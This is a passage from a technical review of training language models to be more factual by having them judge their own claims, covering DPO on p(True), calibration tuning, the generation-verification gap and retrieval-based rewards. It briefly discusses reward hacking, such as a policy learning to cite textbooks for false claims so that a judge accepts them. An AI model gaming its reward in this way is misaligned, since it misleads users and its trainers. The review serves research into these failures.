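4. The judge reads each question with its claim and gives a p(True).
5. The average over all the claims becomes the biography's score.
6. The highest-scoring biographies become winners and the rest losers, and the researchers pair every winner with every loser.
7. DPO trains the model on these pairs.

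If the researchers sample $M$ answers and a share $\alpha$ of them are winners, the number of pairs is

$$\alpha M \times (1-\alpha) M - K$$

where $K$ is the number of pairs with tied scores. With ten answers and the top 30% as winners, there are 3 × 7 = 21 pairs, less any ties. FactTune compares every answer with every other, so it would make up to 45 pairs from the same ten. The actual experiments used the top 30% for LLaMA-7B, which gives up to 189 pairs per person, and the top half for Llama 2 7B, which gives up to 225. The training set contained only 50 people.

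Short answers need no splitting, so the judge scores them whole. For multiple-choice questions, the listed options replace sampled answers. DPO then trains the model to label the option with the highest p(True) as true and the others as false.

### When a confident falsehood wins

Suppose the prompt asks for a biography of an invented chemist, Ana Reyes. The two biographies below share their first two claims, and all the probabilities are made up.

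| Claim | True? | p(True) | Biography A | Biography B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was a chemist | Yes | 0.95 | ✓ | ✓ |
| She was born in Madrid | Yes | 0.90 | ✓ | ✓ |
| She won a Nobel Prize | No | 0.91 | ✓ | |
| She taught at a school in Burgos | Yes | 0.45 | | ✓ |
| **Average p(True)** | | | **0.92** | **0.77** |

Every claim in B is true, but A scores higher because the model is confident about the prize and unsure about the school. DPO then makes the false biography more likely. Sampling might not help, because a model that strongly associates famous chemists with Nobel Prizes may name the prize every time.

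Averaging also discourages detail. If B left out the school, its average would rise to 0.925 and it would narrowly beat A. Adding a claim raises the average only if the claim scores above the current average, so adding a claim with a 90% chance of being true would lower the score of a biography that averages 0.925.

### Tuning the judge's confidence

Zhang and colleagues found that p(True) was often too high, so they also trained the judge, a step they call self-knowledge tuning. They collected 49,862 questions from Wikipedia and 32,500 from BIG-bench, a large set of tests for language models, all with known answers. The model answered each question 30 times. A small language model, DeBERTa, marked an answer as correct if it and the reference answer each implied the other. This produced about 2.5 million training examples. The loss is

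$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,\,a,\,r_+,\,r_-)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\phi(r_+\mid q,a) - \log\pi_\phi(r_-\mid q,a)\big)\Big]$$

The question is $q$, the model's answer is $a$, and the judge is $\pi_\phi$. The right verdict, $r_+$, is "A" (true) for a correct answer and "B" (false) for an incorrect one. The opposite verdict is $r_-$.

This looks like the loss for a reward model, and it simplifies because $\sigma(\log u - \log v) = u/(u+v)$ for any two probabilities $u$ and $v$. Since the judge gives nearly all its probability to the two letters, the loss is roughly the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right verdict.

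That means overconfidence increases the loss. Suppose the judge gives a p(True) of 0.9 to a large group of answers, but only 60% of them are correct. Its average loss is 0.98. If it lowers the score to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.67, the lowest it can reach without learning to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Training therefore pulls the judge's confidence towards the share of answers that are actually correct.

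This works only if the training examples reflect how often the model gives each answer. Suppose a model answers a question 20 times and gives the right year 15 times and five different wrong years once each. If the researchers keep every answer, 75% of the examples are correct. If they remove duplicates, only one of the six remaining examples is correct, and the judge learns to underestimate how likely an answer is to be correct.

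In *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality*, Zhang (2025) tested this on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The untuned judge was clearly overconfident, and tuning with duplicates brought its confidence much closer to its accuracy. Tuning without duplicates made the judge underconfident. When its stated confidence was below 0.7, its accuracy was higher than its stated confidence.

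Tuning also made the judge better at ranking answers. The table shows how often Llama 2 7B gave the right answer a higher p(True) than a randomly chosen wrong one, a measure called AUROC. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Untuned judge | Tuned judge |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 79.8% | 84.7% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 71.7% | 75.7% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 59.5% | 67.1% |
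| MedQA (medical exam) | 52.8% | 60.4% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 51.3% | 59.0% |

On medical questions and misconceptions, the untuned judge did only slightly better than chance, and the tuned judge still chose the wrong answer about 40% of the time.

### What the training achieved

The table below shows the percentage of TruthfulQA multiple-choice questions each model answered correctly and the percentage of claims in the biographies it wrote that Wikipedia supported, measured with FActScore. DoLa is a competing method that changes how a model picks tokens without retraining it.

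| Method | LLaMA-7B, TruthfulQA | LLaMA-7B, biographies | Llama 2 7B, TruthfulQA | Llama 2 7B, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25.6 | 30.7 | 28.9 | 40.5 |
| DoLa | 32.2 | 33.9 | 31.1 | 39.0 |
| FactTune, with agreement | – | 30.9 | – | 42.7 |
| Untuned p(True) | 36.6 | 31.3 | 43.2 | 42.7 |
| Tuned p(True) | 45.5 | 38.3 | 44.1 | 46.5 |

With the tuned judge, both models beat the best competing method by about 13 points on TruthfulQA and about 4 points on biographies. They beat the base models by 15 to 20 points on TruthfulQA and 6 to 8 points on biographies.

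In the biography results, untuned p(True) and agreement among sampled answers scored almost the same with both models, so the results don't show that asking a model is better than sampling its answers. Nearly all of p(True)'s advantage appeared after tuning, which used correct answers from outside the model. Without this tuning, self-judging improved the share of correct claims by only 0.6 points for LLaMA-7B and 2.2 for Llama 2 7B. FactTune did much worse here than in its own paper. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to their small number of training prompts, so both methods might do better with more.

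The TruthfulQA gains also call for caution, because the test measured the trained model's skill at judging answers rather than writing them. The model chose the option with the highest p(True). The tuned Llama 2 judge already chose correctly 44.0% of the time before DPO, on nearly the same questions, so almost none of the gain can be attributed to DPO. A separate test with written answers is more convincing. The share of Llama 2's answers that were both true and informative rose from 39.0% to 53.4% with the tuned judge, but only to 41.1% with the untuned one.

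A model can get a higher percentage of its claims right and still make more false ones, if it makes more claims overall. With the tuned judge, Llama 2's biographies grew from about 21 claims to about 27. On average, correct claims rose from 8.8 to 12.1 and wrong ones from 12.7 to 14.4.

Zhang and colleagues also examined 100 of the errors that the trained Llama 2 model still made on TruthfulQA. Some repeated popular superstitions, such as black cats bringing bad luck. Another answer said that Andrew Wakefield's paper had confirmed a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, although the paper was fraudulent. A model may well assign high confidence to such claims because they appear so often in its training data, as in the Nobel Prize example above.

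### Where outside help remained

The paper's conclusion describes the method as working "without the need for external knowledge or human intervention". That is true of the step where the judge scores a claim, but not of the whole process.

GPT-3.5 split the biographies into claims and wrote the questions. It seems to have done this well, since Zhang and colleagues checked 208 of the claims by hand and found only 8 ambiguous. But it is a closed model, and the method couldn't run without it. GPT-4 wrote the example biographies for the prompts. The tuned judge also learned from more than 82,000 questions with reference answers, so it is a same-base reward model trained on ground truth, while the untuned judge is a frozen copy of the base.

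Outside models also scored most of the results. A fine-tuned GPT-3 graded the written TruthfulQA answers, and GPT-4 compared biographies for qualities such as helpfulness. This is a different kind of dependence because these scores did not influence the training.

Splitting claims takes many calls to the outside model. Chen and colleagues estimate that 30 biographies with 20 claims each would need about 1,200 calls to GPT-3.5 for a single prompt. FactTune would then sample another 12,000 short answers from the open model, while p(True) would need about 600 judgments.

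Tian and colleagues had already tried to avoid using GPT-3.5 by resampling only the names and other specific terms in a text. With this method, 69.3% of the claims in the trained model's biographies were correct, compared with 84.0% when GPT-3.5 extracted the claims. On medical questions, the two methods scored the same.

### Training on factual confidence since 2025

Chen and colleagues' own method, ACPO, uses neither GPT-3.5 nor the reference answers. The model answers each question 30 times, and a simple program splits the answers into sentences. A small embedding model then represents each sentence's meaning as a list of numbers and groups similar sentences. Each sentence adds a point to its answer's score if its group has at least two members and subtracts a point if it stands alone. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair for DPO.

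FactAlign, the main comparison, takes its labels from GPT-3.5 and Wikipedia. The numbers are percentages of correct claims, again from FActScore.

| Model and test | Before | FactAlign | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, long factual answers | 79.8 | 83.3 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, biographies | 55.9 | 57.1 | 58.0 |
| Phi-3 Mini, long factual answers | 78.0 | 81.2 | 84.6 |
| Phi-3 Mini, biographies | 41.7 | 47.1 | 51.8 |

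ACPO beat the supervised method in three of the four comparisons, and averaged 1.95 points higher across all four. But Phi-3's long answers went from 90 claims to 71, so the number of correct claims fell from about 70 to 60, while FactAlign raised it to about 92. Llama 3's answers grew longer and contained more correct claims.

ACPO's independence also makes its checks crude. A false statement needs to appear only twice in 30 answers to earn a point. Two sentences that differ only in a birth year may also be similar enough to land in the same group.

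Other researchers have looked for signs of confidence inside the network. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state as the model processes a claim and predicts whether the claim is true. The method has the model write about a subject, removes the claims the probe rejects, and fine-tunes the model on the rest. In biographies by Mistral 7B Instruct, the share of correct claims rose from 29.6% to 76.6%.

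Much of that gain came from shorter biographies, which shrank from 63 claims to about 10 because the training texts were short. Keeping claims at random raised accuracy to 53.4%. A filter that kept only claims supported by a reference document is a more informative comparison, and it reached 69.5%. The probe did better than the document filter in all nine combinations of model and subject, though once by only 0.1 points.

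Surprisingly, a model's own confidence can select better training data than a trusted document can. One likely reason is that the document filter keeps lucky guesses, while the probe can remove them if the model's internal state indicates uncertainty. The probe still needed labels based on documents, but only for a separate and fairly small set of subjects, such as 250 people for the biographies.

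*Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes to reward a policy during reinforcement learning. One probe finds factual statements in the text, and another predicts whether they are false. Both read the internal states of the frozen base model rather than those of the policy, which should make it harder for the policy to evade them by changing its own internal states. The probes were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model that checked statements with a web search, so they partly depend on that model, as Prometheus does on GPT-4.

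Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, also do their fact-checking in advance. The base model answers each question eight times, and a verifier checks the claims against a stored copy of Wikipedia. The supported claims form a checklist of facts that the base model can state. A small reward model, trained on the supported and refuted claims, scores new claims without looking anything up. During GRPO, the policy earns rewards for covering the checklist and for making claims that the reward model scores as true.

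The checklist penalizes answers that leave too much out. In the Ana Reyes example, if one of the base model's eight answers mentioned the school in Burgos and Wikipedia confirmed it, a biography that left out the school would lose part of its reward. Li and colleagues report a better balance between accuracy and coverage than with rewards based on FActScore, which raised accuracy but made the policy leave out more facts.

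A model can also learn to check itself as part of its answer. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) fine-tunes models on examples in which an answer is followed by a check of whether it is valid. Training skips any stage of an example that contains a false statement, so the model doesn't learn to repeat it. The method reduced false answers while largely preserving the number of questions the models answered, but it requires a way to identify the false stages beforehand.

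*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) has the model state its confidence in each claim but keeps that confidence out of the factuality reward. If an answer with $N$ claims meets the format's requirements, its reward is

$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{N}(z_k - \epsilon)$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if claim $k$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and $\epsilon$ is a fixed cost for each claim. A claim with probability $p$ of being correct changes the expected reward by $p-\epsilon$. If the cost were 0.5, for example, a claim with an 80% chance of being correct would add 0.3 on average, and one with a 30% chance would subtract 0.2. Unlike an average, this sum rewards every claim that is likely enough to be true, however confident the model is about the others.

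Updates from this reward skip the tokens that state the model's confidence, so they don't directly train the model to state higher confidence. But each $z_k$ is a correctness label, so this method depends on ground truth throughout the factuality stage.

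## How well self-judgement matches the facts

A model that grades its own factual answers can improve them only if it is better at checking facts than at stating them. People often recognize names they couldn't recall, so the same is plausible for models. The question "Is Paris the capital of France?" also has only two possible answers, while "What is the capital of France?" has thousands. But without a source to consult, the model draws on the same training for both questions, so the advantage could be very small. A 2024 paper found almost no advantage on trivia questions, but a 2026 paper found a clear one for some kinds of facts.

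### What a judge can add

The generation-verification gap, as Song, Zhang and colleagues defined it in *Mind the Gap* (2024), is the accuracy that a policy gains when a judge filters or reweights its answers. If the judge gives answer $y$ to question $x$ the weight $w(x,y)$, the policy $\pi$ becomes

$$\pi_w(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,w(x,y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi(y'\mid x)\,w(x,y')}$$

and the gap is

$$\text{gap}=J(\pi_w)-J(\pi)$$

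where $J$ is the average accuracy over all questions. With self-judging, the weights come from the policy's own model. In the simplest case, the weight is 1 for an answer that the judge accepts and 0 for one that it rejects. If the weight is instead $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$, then $\pi_w$ is the ideal policy from which DPO starts, so the gap also shows how much one perfect round of training on the judge's scores would gain.

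Suppose a policy writes 100 answers and 40 are right. A judge that accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones keeps 32 right answers and 24 wrong ones. Accuracy among those 56 answers is 57%, up from 40%. A judge that accepts 80% of both kinds keeps 32 right answers and 48 wrong ones, so accuracy stays at 40%.

In general, if $a$ is the policy's accuracy, $t$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts and $f$ its false-positive rate, then

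$$\text{accuracy after filtering}=\frac{a\,t}{a\,t+(1-a)\,f}$$

For a given policy, the accuracy of the accepted answers depends only on the ratio of $t$ to $f$. A much stricter judge that accepted 20% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones would also raise accuracy to 57%, but it would keep only 14 of the 100 answers.

A policy that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most 1 point, however good the judge is. Song and colleagues therefore also calculate a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room for improvement. In the first example it is 17 out of a possible 60 points, or 29%. (They calculate it for each question and then average.)

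Pooling answers to different questions can make a judge look more useful than it is. If a policy answers each of ten questions ten times, and always gets four of the questions right and the other six wrong, a judge could separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly and still not improve the answer to any question. DPO and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt, so they need a judge that can tell a question's right answers from its wrong ones.

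### Almost no gap on trivia

Song and colleagues measured the gap on base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and then judged them. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the relative gap generally grew with pretraining compute. When Qwen2 models reasoned before giving a score out of 10, the relative gap rose from 1.6% for the smallest model to 14.3% for the largest. The absolute gap showed no such trend, partly because larger models had fewer mistakes left to remove.

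The trivia test used 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. The models' accuracy ranged from 6% to 46%, so most had much room to improve, but self-judgement never raised it by more than 0.8 percentage points and sometimes lowered it. The table shows the absolute gap, in percentage points, for the four Qwen2 models.

| Model size | School mathematics | Trivia | Small Sudoku puzzles |
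|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1.5B | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B | 4.7 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| 72B | 2.4 | 0.3 | 17.0 |

Sudoku contrasts most clearly with trivia because checking a completed grid requires only a careful search for repeated numbers, not outside knowledge. Most models still couldn't check grids reliably, but the largest Qwen2 model could, and filtering nearly tripled its accuracy from 8.8%. Song and colleagues suggest that checking trivia answers is no easier than producing them, because a model that hasn't learned a fact can't do either.

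Repeating the cycle of judging and training on GSM8K shrank the gap almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The policy's answers also became less varied, and the share of problems it solved at least once in many attempts fell. This narrowing didn't happen when correct answers replaced the judge, but it did when a 72-billion-parameter model judged a 7-billion-parameter policy. The likely cause is that training concentrated the policy on wrong answers that the judge accepted.

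### Recognizing a fact before stating it

It is hard to study how a model learns real facts, because nobody can count how often each one appeared in its pretraining data. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, avoided this problem by inventing 150 facts about politics, medicine, religion, science, society and social bias. One was that the substance Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact and fine-tuned models on them. They used a small model (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger one (11 to 14 billion) from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families.

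After each pass through the sentences, the researchers asked the model to name the cure, confirm the right cure and reject a wrong one. None of these questions appeared in the training data. To catch models that simply agree, they asked both whether each answer was correct and whether it was incorrect. They also asked about real diseases such as malaria, to check that the model hadn't started recommending Hoibalbali for everything.

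All eight models learned to check facts before they could state them. For a while, a model could judge whether a proposed cure was correct at well above chance, but could almost never name the cure itself. This gap usually closed with more training, although the smaller Phi-4 model still had one at the end. The training loss fell smoothly, so a developer couldn't have told from the loss alone when the gap opened or closed.

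Davidson and colleagues next trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences based on Wikipedia. The models quickly lost the ability to state the invented facts. Their ability to check those facts declined more slowly and then levelled off, and it stayed higher in larger models and in those that had trained on the facts for longer. This is encouraging for self-judging, because a policy that has stopped stating a fact during later training may still be able to recognize it.

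In the last experiment, the researchers replaced the original cure with a new one in every training sentence and continued training. The models switched to naming the new cure, but when asked to check, they accepted the old one as well, which Davidson and colleagues call a "multi-verse" state. The new sentences contained no statement that the old answer was wrong, and real updates often lack one too. For example, a news report about a new prime minister may not mention that the previous one has left office.

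A self-judge in this state can't remove outdated answers. Suppose three of the policy's four answers name the new prime minister and one names the old one, and the judge gives all four full marks. Every advantage in GRPO is then zero, so the policy will keep giving the old name about a quarter of the time.

### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, the flagship models of OpenAI and Google at the time. They couldn't control what these models had trained on, so they chose three kinds of facts from 2002 to 2024 that receive very different amounts of coverage. Closing values of the S&P 500, an index of US share prices, get the most coverage, NBA basketball scores get less, and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers get very little. They made the wrong answers by slightly changing the right ones, for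 example by altering a closing value by up to 2%.

The table averages the results over the three kinds of facts, with the models set to low reasoning effort. The last column is the share of right answers accepted divided by the share of wrong answers accepted. A ratio of 1 would mean that filtering does not increase the proportion of right answers.

| Model | States the right answer | Accepts the right answer | Accepts a wrong answer | Ratio |
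|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 17% | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 25% | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 44% | 1.8 |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 36% | 2.3 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 46% | 1.5 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 71% | 0.7 |

Within each family, smaller models were worse both at making accurate statements and at checking them. Davidson and colleagues report that the gap between the two widens in smaller models, because they subtract the accuracy of a model's statements from the accuracy of its verdicts without adjusting for guessing. By that measure, GPT 5.4 Nano has the widest gap in its family, at 39 points. But fewer than half of Nano's yes-or-no verdicts were right, which is worse than guessing, so filtering with them would do harm.

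More reasoning didn't help much. Raising GPT 5.4 Mini's reasoning effort from low to medium increased the share of right answers it accepted from 71% to 91%, but also increased the share of wrong answers it accepted from 46% to 57%. The ratio between the two rates rose only from 1.5 to 1.6, so the model had mainly become more likely to accept answers, right or wrong.

The amount of coverage had the effect expected from the experiments with invented facts. For the oldest and least-covered events, the models could neither state nor check the facts. With more coverage, a gap opened between the two abilities, and with still more, it closed. Share prices reached this last stage earliest, and lottery numbers didn't fully reach it for any year.

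Basketball scores from 2013 fall in the middle stage. GPT 5.4 gave the right score about half the time. When checking scores, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Suppose Alice has the right score for one of these games, Bob has a wrong one, and they ask GPT 5.4 to check both. If its two verdicts are independent, it will accept only Alice's score 70% of the time and only Bob's 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it will accept both or neither.

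The models also judged facts that they wouldn't state. Gemini 3.1 Pro often declined to give lottery numbers, and GPT 5.4 Nano declined most questions about the less-covered facts, but no model declined to give a verdict. One model accepted the numbers for a 2002 draw on the grounds that specific statements in such prompts usually come from real records. A self-judge that behaves like this could reward guesses on questions where the policy would otherwise have said "I don't know".

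Davidson and colleagues also looked for a real-world version of the multi-verse state in the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. Models were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held the given position a week earlier or later. This difference may partly reflect difficulty, since a song that was third last week is probably still near third place.

### Why the two papers disagree

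Davidson and colleagues attribute the near-zero gap in *Mind the Gap* to how often the facts appeared in training. On their account, the facts in Natural Questions were common enough for the models to have reached the last stage, where they can check facts as well as they can state them.

That can't be the whole explanation, because those models got more than half of the questions wrong. But the gap is also near zero for facts so rare that a model can neither state nor check them. A test that mixes very common facts with very rare ones would show almost no gap overall, even if the gap were large for facts in between. Natural Questions may be such a mixture. If so, the papers are compatible, and self-judging should help most with facts that appear a moderate number of times in a model's training data.

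The studies also tested different skills. In *Mind the Gap*, Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers, while Davidson and colleagues gave models one right and one wrong answer to each question. The models in Song's study judged trivia answers immediately, giving a probability of "Correct" or "Incorrect". This method was erratic on mathematics, where filtering with it lowered one 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy by almost 6 points. A better method might have found some gap on trivia as well.

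Evidence for that comes from *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), which sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 difficult questions, such as who a person's spouse is or which record label released an album. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, the researchers measured how often a score ranked a right answer above a wrong one. P(True) did better than the probability of writing the answer. A probe of the model's internal state did better still, with an average result 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best score based on the model's output probabilities.

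Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers improved accuracy by a relative 12%, enough to raise a model from 25% to 28%. So judging can improve answers to hard factual questions, but the gain was modest and relied on a probe trained on about 2,000 questions with known answers.

For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, but the model never wrote that answer in 1,000 attempts, so the researchers had to add it to the list themselves. A self-judge can reward only what the policy writes, so training on its scores could not have reinforced those answers to produce a larger gain.

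### A model's own mistakes

In training, the wrong answers given to a judge come from the policy, and they are harder to spot than altered basketball scores. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested whether Google's Gemma 3 27B could spot its own wrong answers. The model gave short answers to 7,227 trivia questions from the TriviaQA test, and 75.5% were right. The researchers then showed the model each answer and asked whether it was correct.

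Gemma confirmed 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. By the formula above, discarding the answers it rejected would leave a set about 82% correct. When Kumaran and colleagues instead let the model revise its answers, accuracy rose to 79.2%. The model changed nearly all the wrong answers it had caught, but only about a third of the changed answers were right.

To compare Gemma's own mistakes with another model's, the researchers had GPT-4o write wrong answers to 1,929 of the questions. They measured how well Gemma told right answers from wrong ones on a scale where 0 means not at all. It scored 1.67 on its own answers, 2.57 when the wrong answers were plausible ones from GPT-4o and 5.08 when they were absurd. The prompt called GPT-4o's answers "the candidate's" instead of "your answer", which may account for some of the difference. But the result fits Kadavath and colleagues'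 earlier finding that a model has more trouble catching its own mistakes. The ratios for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 are therefore probably higher than they would be on those models' own answers.

Before being asked to check, Gemma had also rated its confidence in words, from "no chance" to "almost certain". Right answers got a higher rating than wrong ones about 74% of the time, close to the 76% for the probability of the answer's tokens. The ratings were better calibrated, though, with an average error of 13 percentage points, compared with 20 for the token probabilities.

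### Judges from other families

If a model has trouble catching its own mistakes, a different model might do better. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine tests. It measured verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the answers a judge accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well in trials where a model made up to ten attempts, stopping when the judge accepted an answer.

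Models gained least from judging themselves, somewhat more from judges in their own family and most from judges in other families. The kind of task also made a difference:

| Kind of task | Tests | Gain from judging |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Sudoku, 3SAT | Larger |
| Mathematics problems | GSM8K, AIME | Larger |
| Matrix multiplication | Generated problems | Smaller |
| Everyday and specialist knowledge | CommonsenseQA, GPQA, MMLU | Smaller |

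In *Mind the Gap*, checking the answer to a knowledge question takes much the same knowledge as answering it. Matrix multiplication belongs with these questions because the judge has no quicker way to check a product than to recompute it.

Stronger models weren't better at improving their own answers. The models that solved the most problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong solutions, perhaps because their few remaining mistakes were harder to find. Qwen3 and DeepSeek's reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging themselves. A model that has already checked its work while solving a problem has little to gain from checking it again, and Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

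Comparing verifier gain across families can exaggerate the advantage of an outside judge. When a strong model judges itself, accuracy is already high, so there is less room for improvement than when it judges a weaker model. Unlike the relative gap, verifier gain doesn't correct for this. But even among outside judges, those whose own solutions were more similar to the policy's accepted more wrong answers.

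The study by Lu and colleagues doesn't show that an outside judge needs a different base. They counted a base model and its fine-tuned version as separate families, and the DeepSeek models they used were Qwen models trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, so some of the "cross-family" pairs shared a base and differed only in later training. Perhaps a team could get some of the benefit by training its judge differently from its policy, but the reported averages don't separate same-base pairs from the rest.

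An outside judge can also share the policy's factual mistakes. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same wrong answer for 3% of the altered share prices, 17% of the basketball scores and 40% of the lottery numbers. These rates were 3.3, 2.3 and 1.4 times what they would be if the two models' errors were unrelated. Both models probably struggle with the same poorly covered dates.

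### How far to trust stated confidence

Recent models still tend to be overconfident about facts, some much more than others. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested AI agents on answering questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the ordinary version of the test and slightly overconfident in the version that buried the evidence.

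Nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's scores were between 90 and 100. Even with the average corrected, these scores would be awkward to use as a reward because they barely distinguish one answer from another. GRPO would magnify the small differences between them, including meaningless ones.

Accuracy is a poor guide to calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and measured the squared error between their stated confidence and whether each answer was correct. Tan and colleagues used the same measure as a training reward. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. Several models did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports chance-level confidence, while two did better than the human tester. Larger models and more reasoning effort generally improved calibration, but newer models weren't always better than older ones.

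Difficulty also affects calibration. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tests estimates with different margins of error. With a margin of 20 years, models were underconfident, with an average confidence of 80.5% when their actual chance of being right was 92.0%. As the margin narrowed and the task became harder, their confidence fell too little and they moved towards overconfidence. A correction fitted on easy questions could therefore fail on hard ones, as it did in Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiments with mathematics.

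*From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025) found that every model it tested on software development questions was overconfident, although answers with higher confidence were more often right. This pattern is common, and it means a confidence score can help rank answers even when its value is wrong.

A model's ability to give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones seems to depend less on its size. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) compared four open models with one frontier model on common misconceptions, academic subjects and medical exams, and found no consistent relationship between this ability and either model size or subject difficulty.

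The same experiments showed that choosing an answer and estimating confidence in it may need different prompts. When a model compared several of its own answers and picked one, its picks were among the most accurate, but the comparison scores were usually the worst guide to whether the pick was right. Asking the model separately about the chosen answer gave a better estimate of whether it was correct. The comparison may be enough for making preference pairs, but a team would want the separate estimate to decide when the model should answer "I don't know".

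Training can also make self-checking more selective. On TriviaQA, the trained self-check from *Do I Really Know?* kept substantially more correct answers than knowledge probing, which avoided mistakes mainly by refusing more often.

All of this assumes that someone asks the model to check. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), models often let false statements pass in ordinary requests for information but challenged them more often when asked to verify them. They also objected less to statements attributed to a textbook than to those attributed to a friend. A grading prompt for facts should probably ask about each claim directly and leave out any authority the answer cites. Otherwise, a policy might learn to attribute false claims to textbooks.

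### From short answers to long ones

These measurements mostly concern short answers, and a judge's errors add up over a long one. Suppose two biographies each make 20 claims, with 18 true in the first and 16 in the second. A judge that performs as Gemma 3 27B did on trivia rejects 2% of true claims and 32% of false ones. If it scores each biography by the number of claims it accepts, it rejects on average 1.0 claims in the first and 1.6 in the second.

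If the verdicts are independent, the better biography scores higher only about 53% of the time, the two tie 26% of the time, and the worse one scores higher 21% of the time. Excluding ties, roughly 70% of the preference pairs would be correct. That may be enough to improve a policy slowly over many examples, but more than a quarter of the pairs would train it to prefer the biography with more false claims.

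Real verdicts are unlikely to be independent. A judge that wrongly accepts the claim that a chemist won a Nobel Prize may also accept false claims about the prize's year and ceremony. Several errors could then pass together, so grading more claims would help less than this calculation suggests.

### Falsehoods that a model has learned

Even a large generation-verification gap doesn't help with a falsehood a model learned thoroughly in training, because the model both generates the falsehood and scores it as correct. Better average calibration doesn't solve this, because 90% of the answers a judge scores at 0.9 can be correct even if it gives that score to the same falsehood every time.

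If the policy always gives the false answer, filtering cannot select a better one, and the gap for that question is zero. The result can be worse if the policy is sometimes right. Suppose the policy gives a popular false answer three times and the true answer once, and its judge scores the false answer at 0.9 and the true one at 0.3. Under GRPO, each false answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and the true one gets −1.73. Training then makes the policy less likely to give the true answer.

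Zhou found no reward hacking on TruthfulQA, but the model already made few mistakes there, so it had few falsehoods to reinforce. The risk of reinforcing a falsehood is greatest when it is common in the training data and its correction is rare.

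## Rewards that check facts against retrieved evidence

A judge that has learned a falsehood will keep approving it, so some training methods give the judge search results or encyclopedia pages to check claims against, which makes it rely less on memory. The reward can come from FActScore, which checks claims against Wikipedia, or from the newer VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims and checks them using Google Search.

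Both tools use a language model to split the answer into atomic claims. A search then finds passages related to each claim, and a model checks whether the passages support it. A formula combines the results, usually into precision, the share of claims that are supported.

A judge with a list of Nobel laureates could reject the false claim that Ana Reyes, a fictional chemist, won the prize. But it might also reject the true claim that she taught at a school in Burgos if no retrieved page mentions it.

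The model that checks claims against the retrieved documents can be closed, open or built from the policy's own base, so a team can choose separately whether to rely on a closed judge and whether to rely on a judge's memory. Scoring claims with p(True) avoids the closed judge but still relies on the model's memory. If the same model reads a relevant Wikipedia passage first, it needs to understand the passage but doesn't need to have learned the fact.

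### Precision, detail and relevance

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2026, first released in August 2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before writing long factual answers. They decided against letting a judge without documents assign the reward, because even the strongest models make up facts and struggle to check long answers.

A separate experiment supports that decision. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained Qwen3-8B on a judge's ratings of overall quality, and the share of wrong claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. A judge that rated only factual accuracy might have done better.

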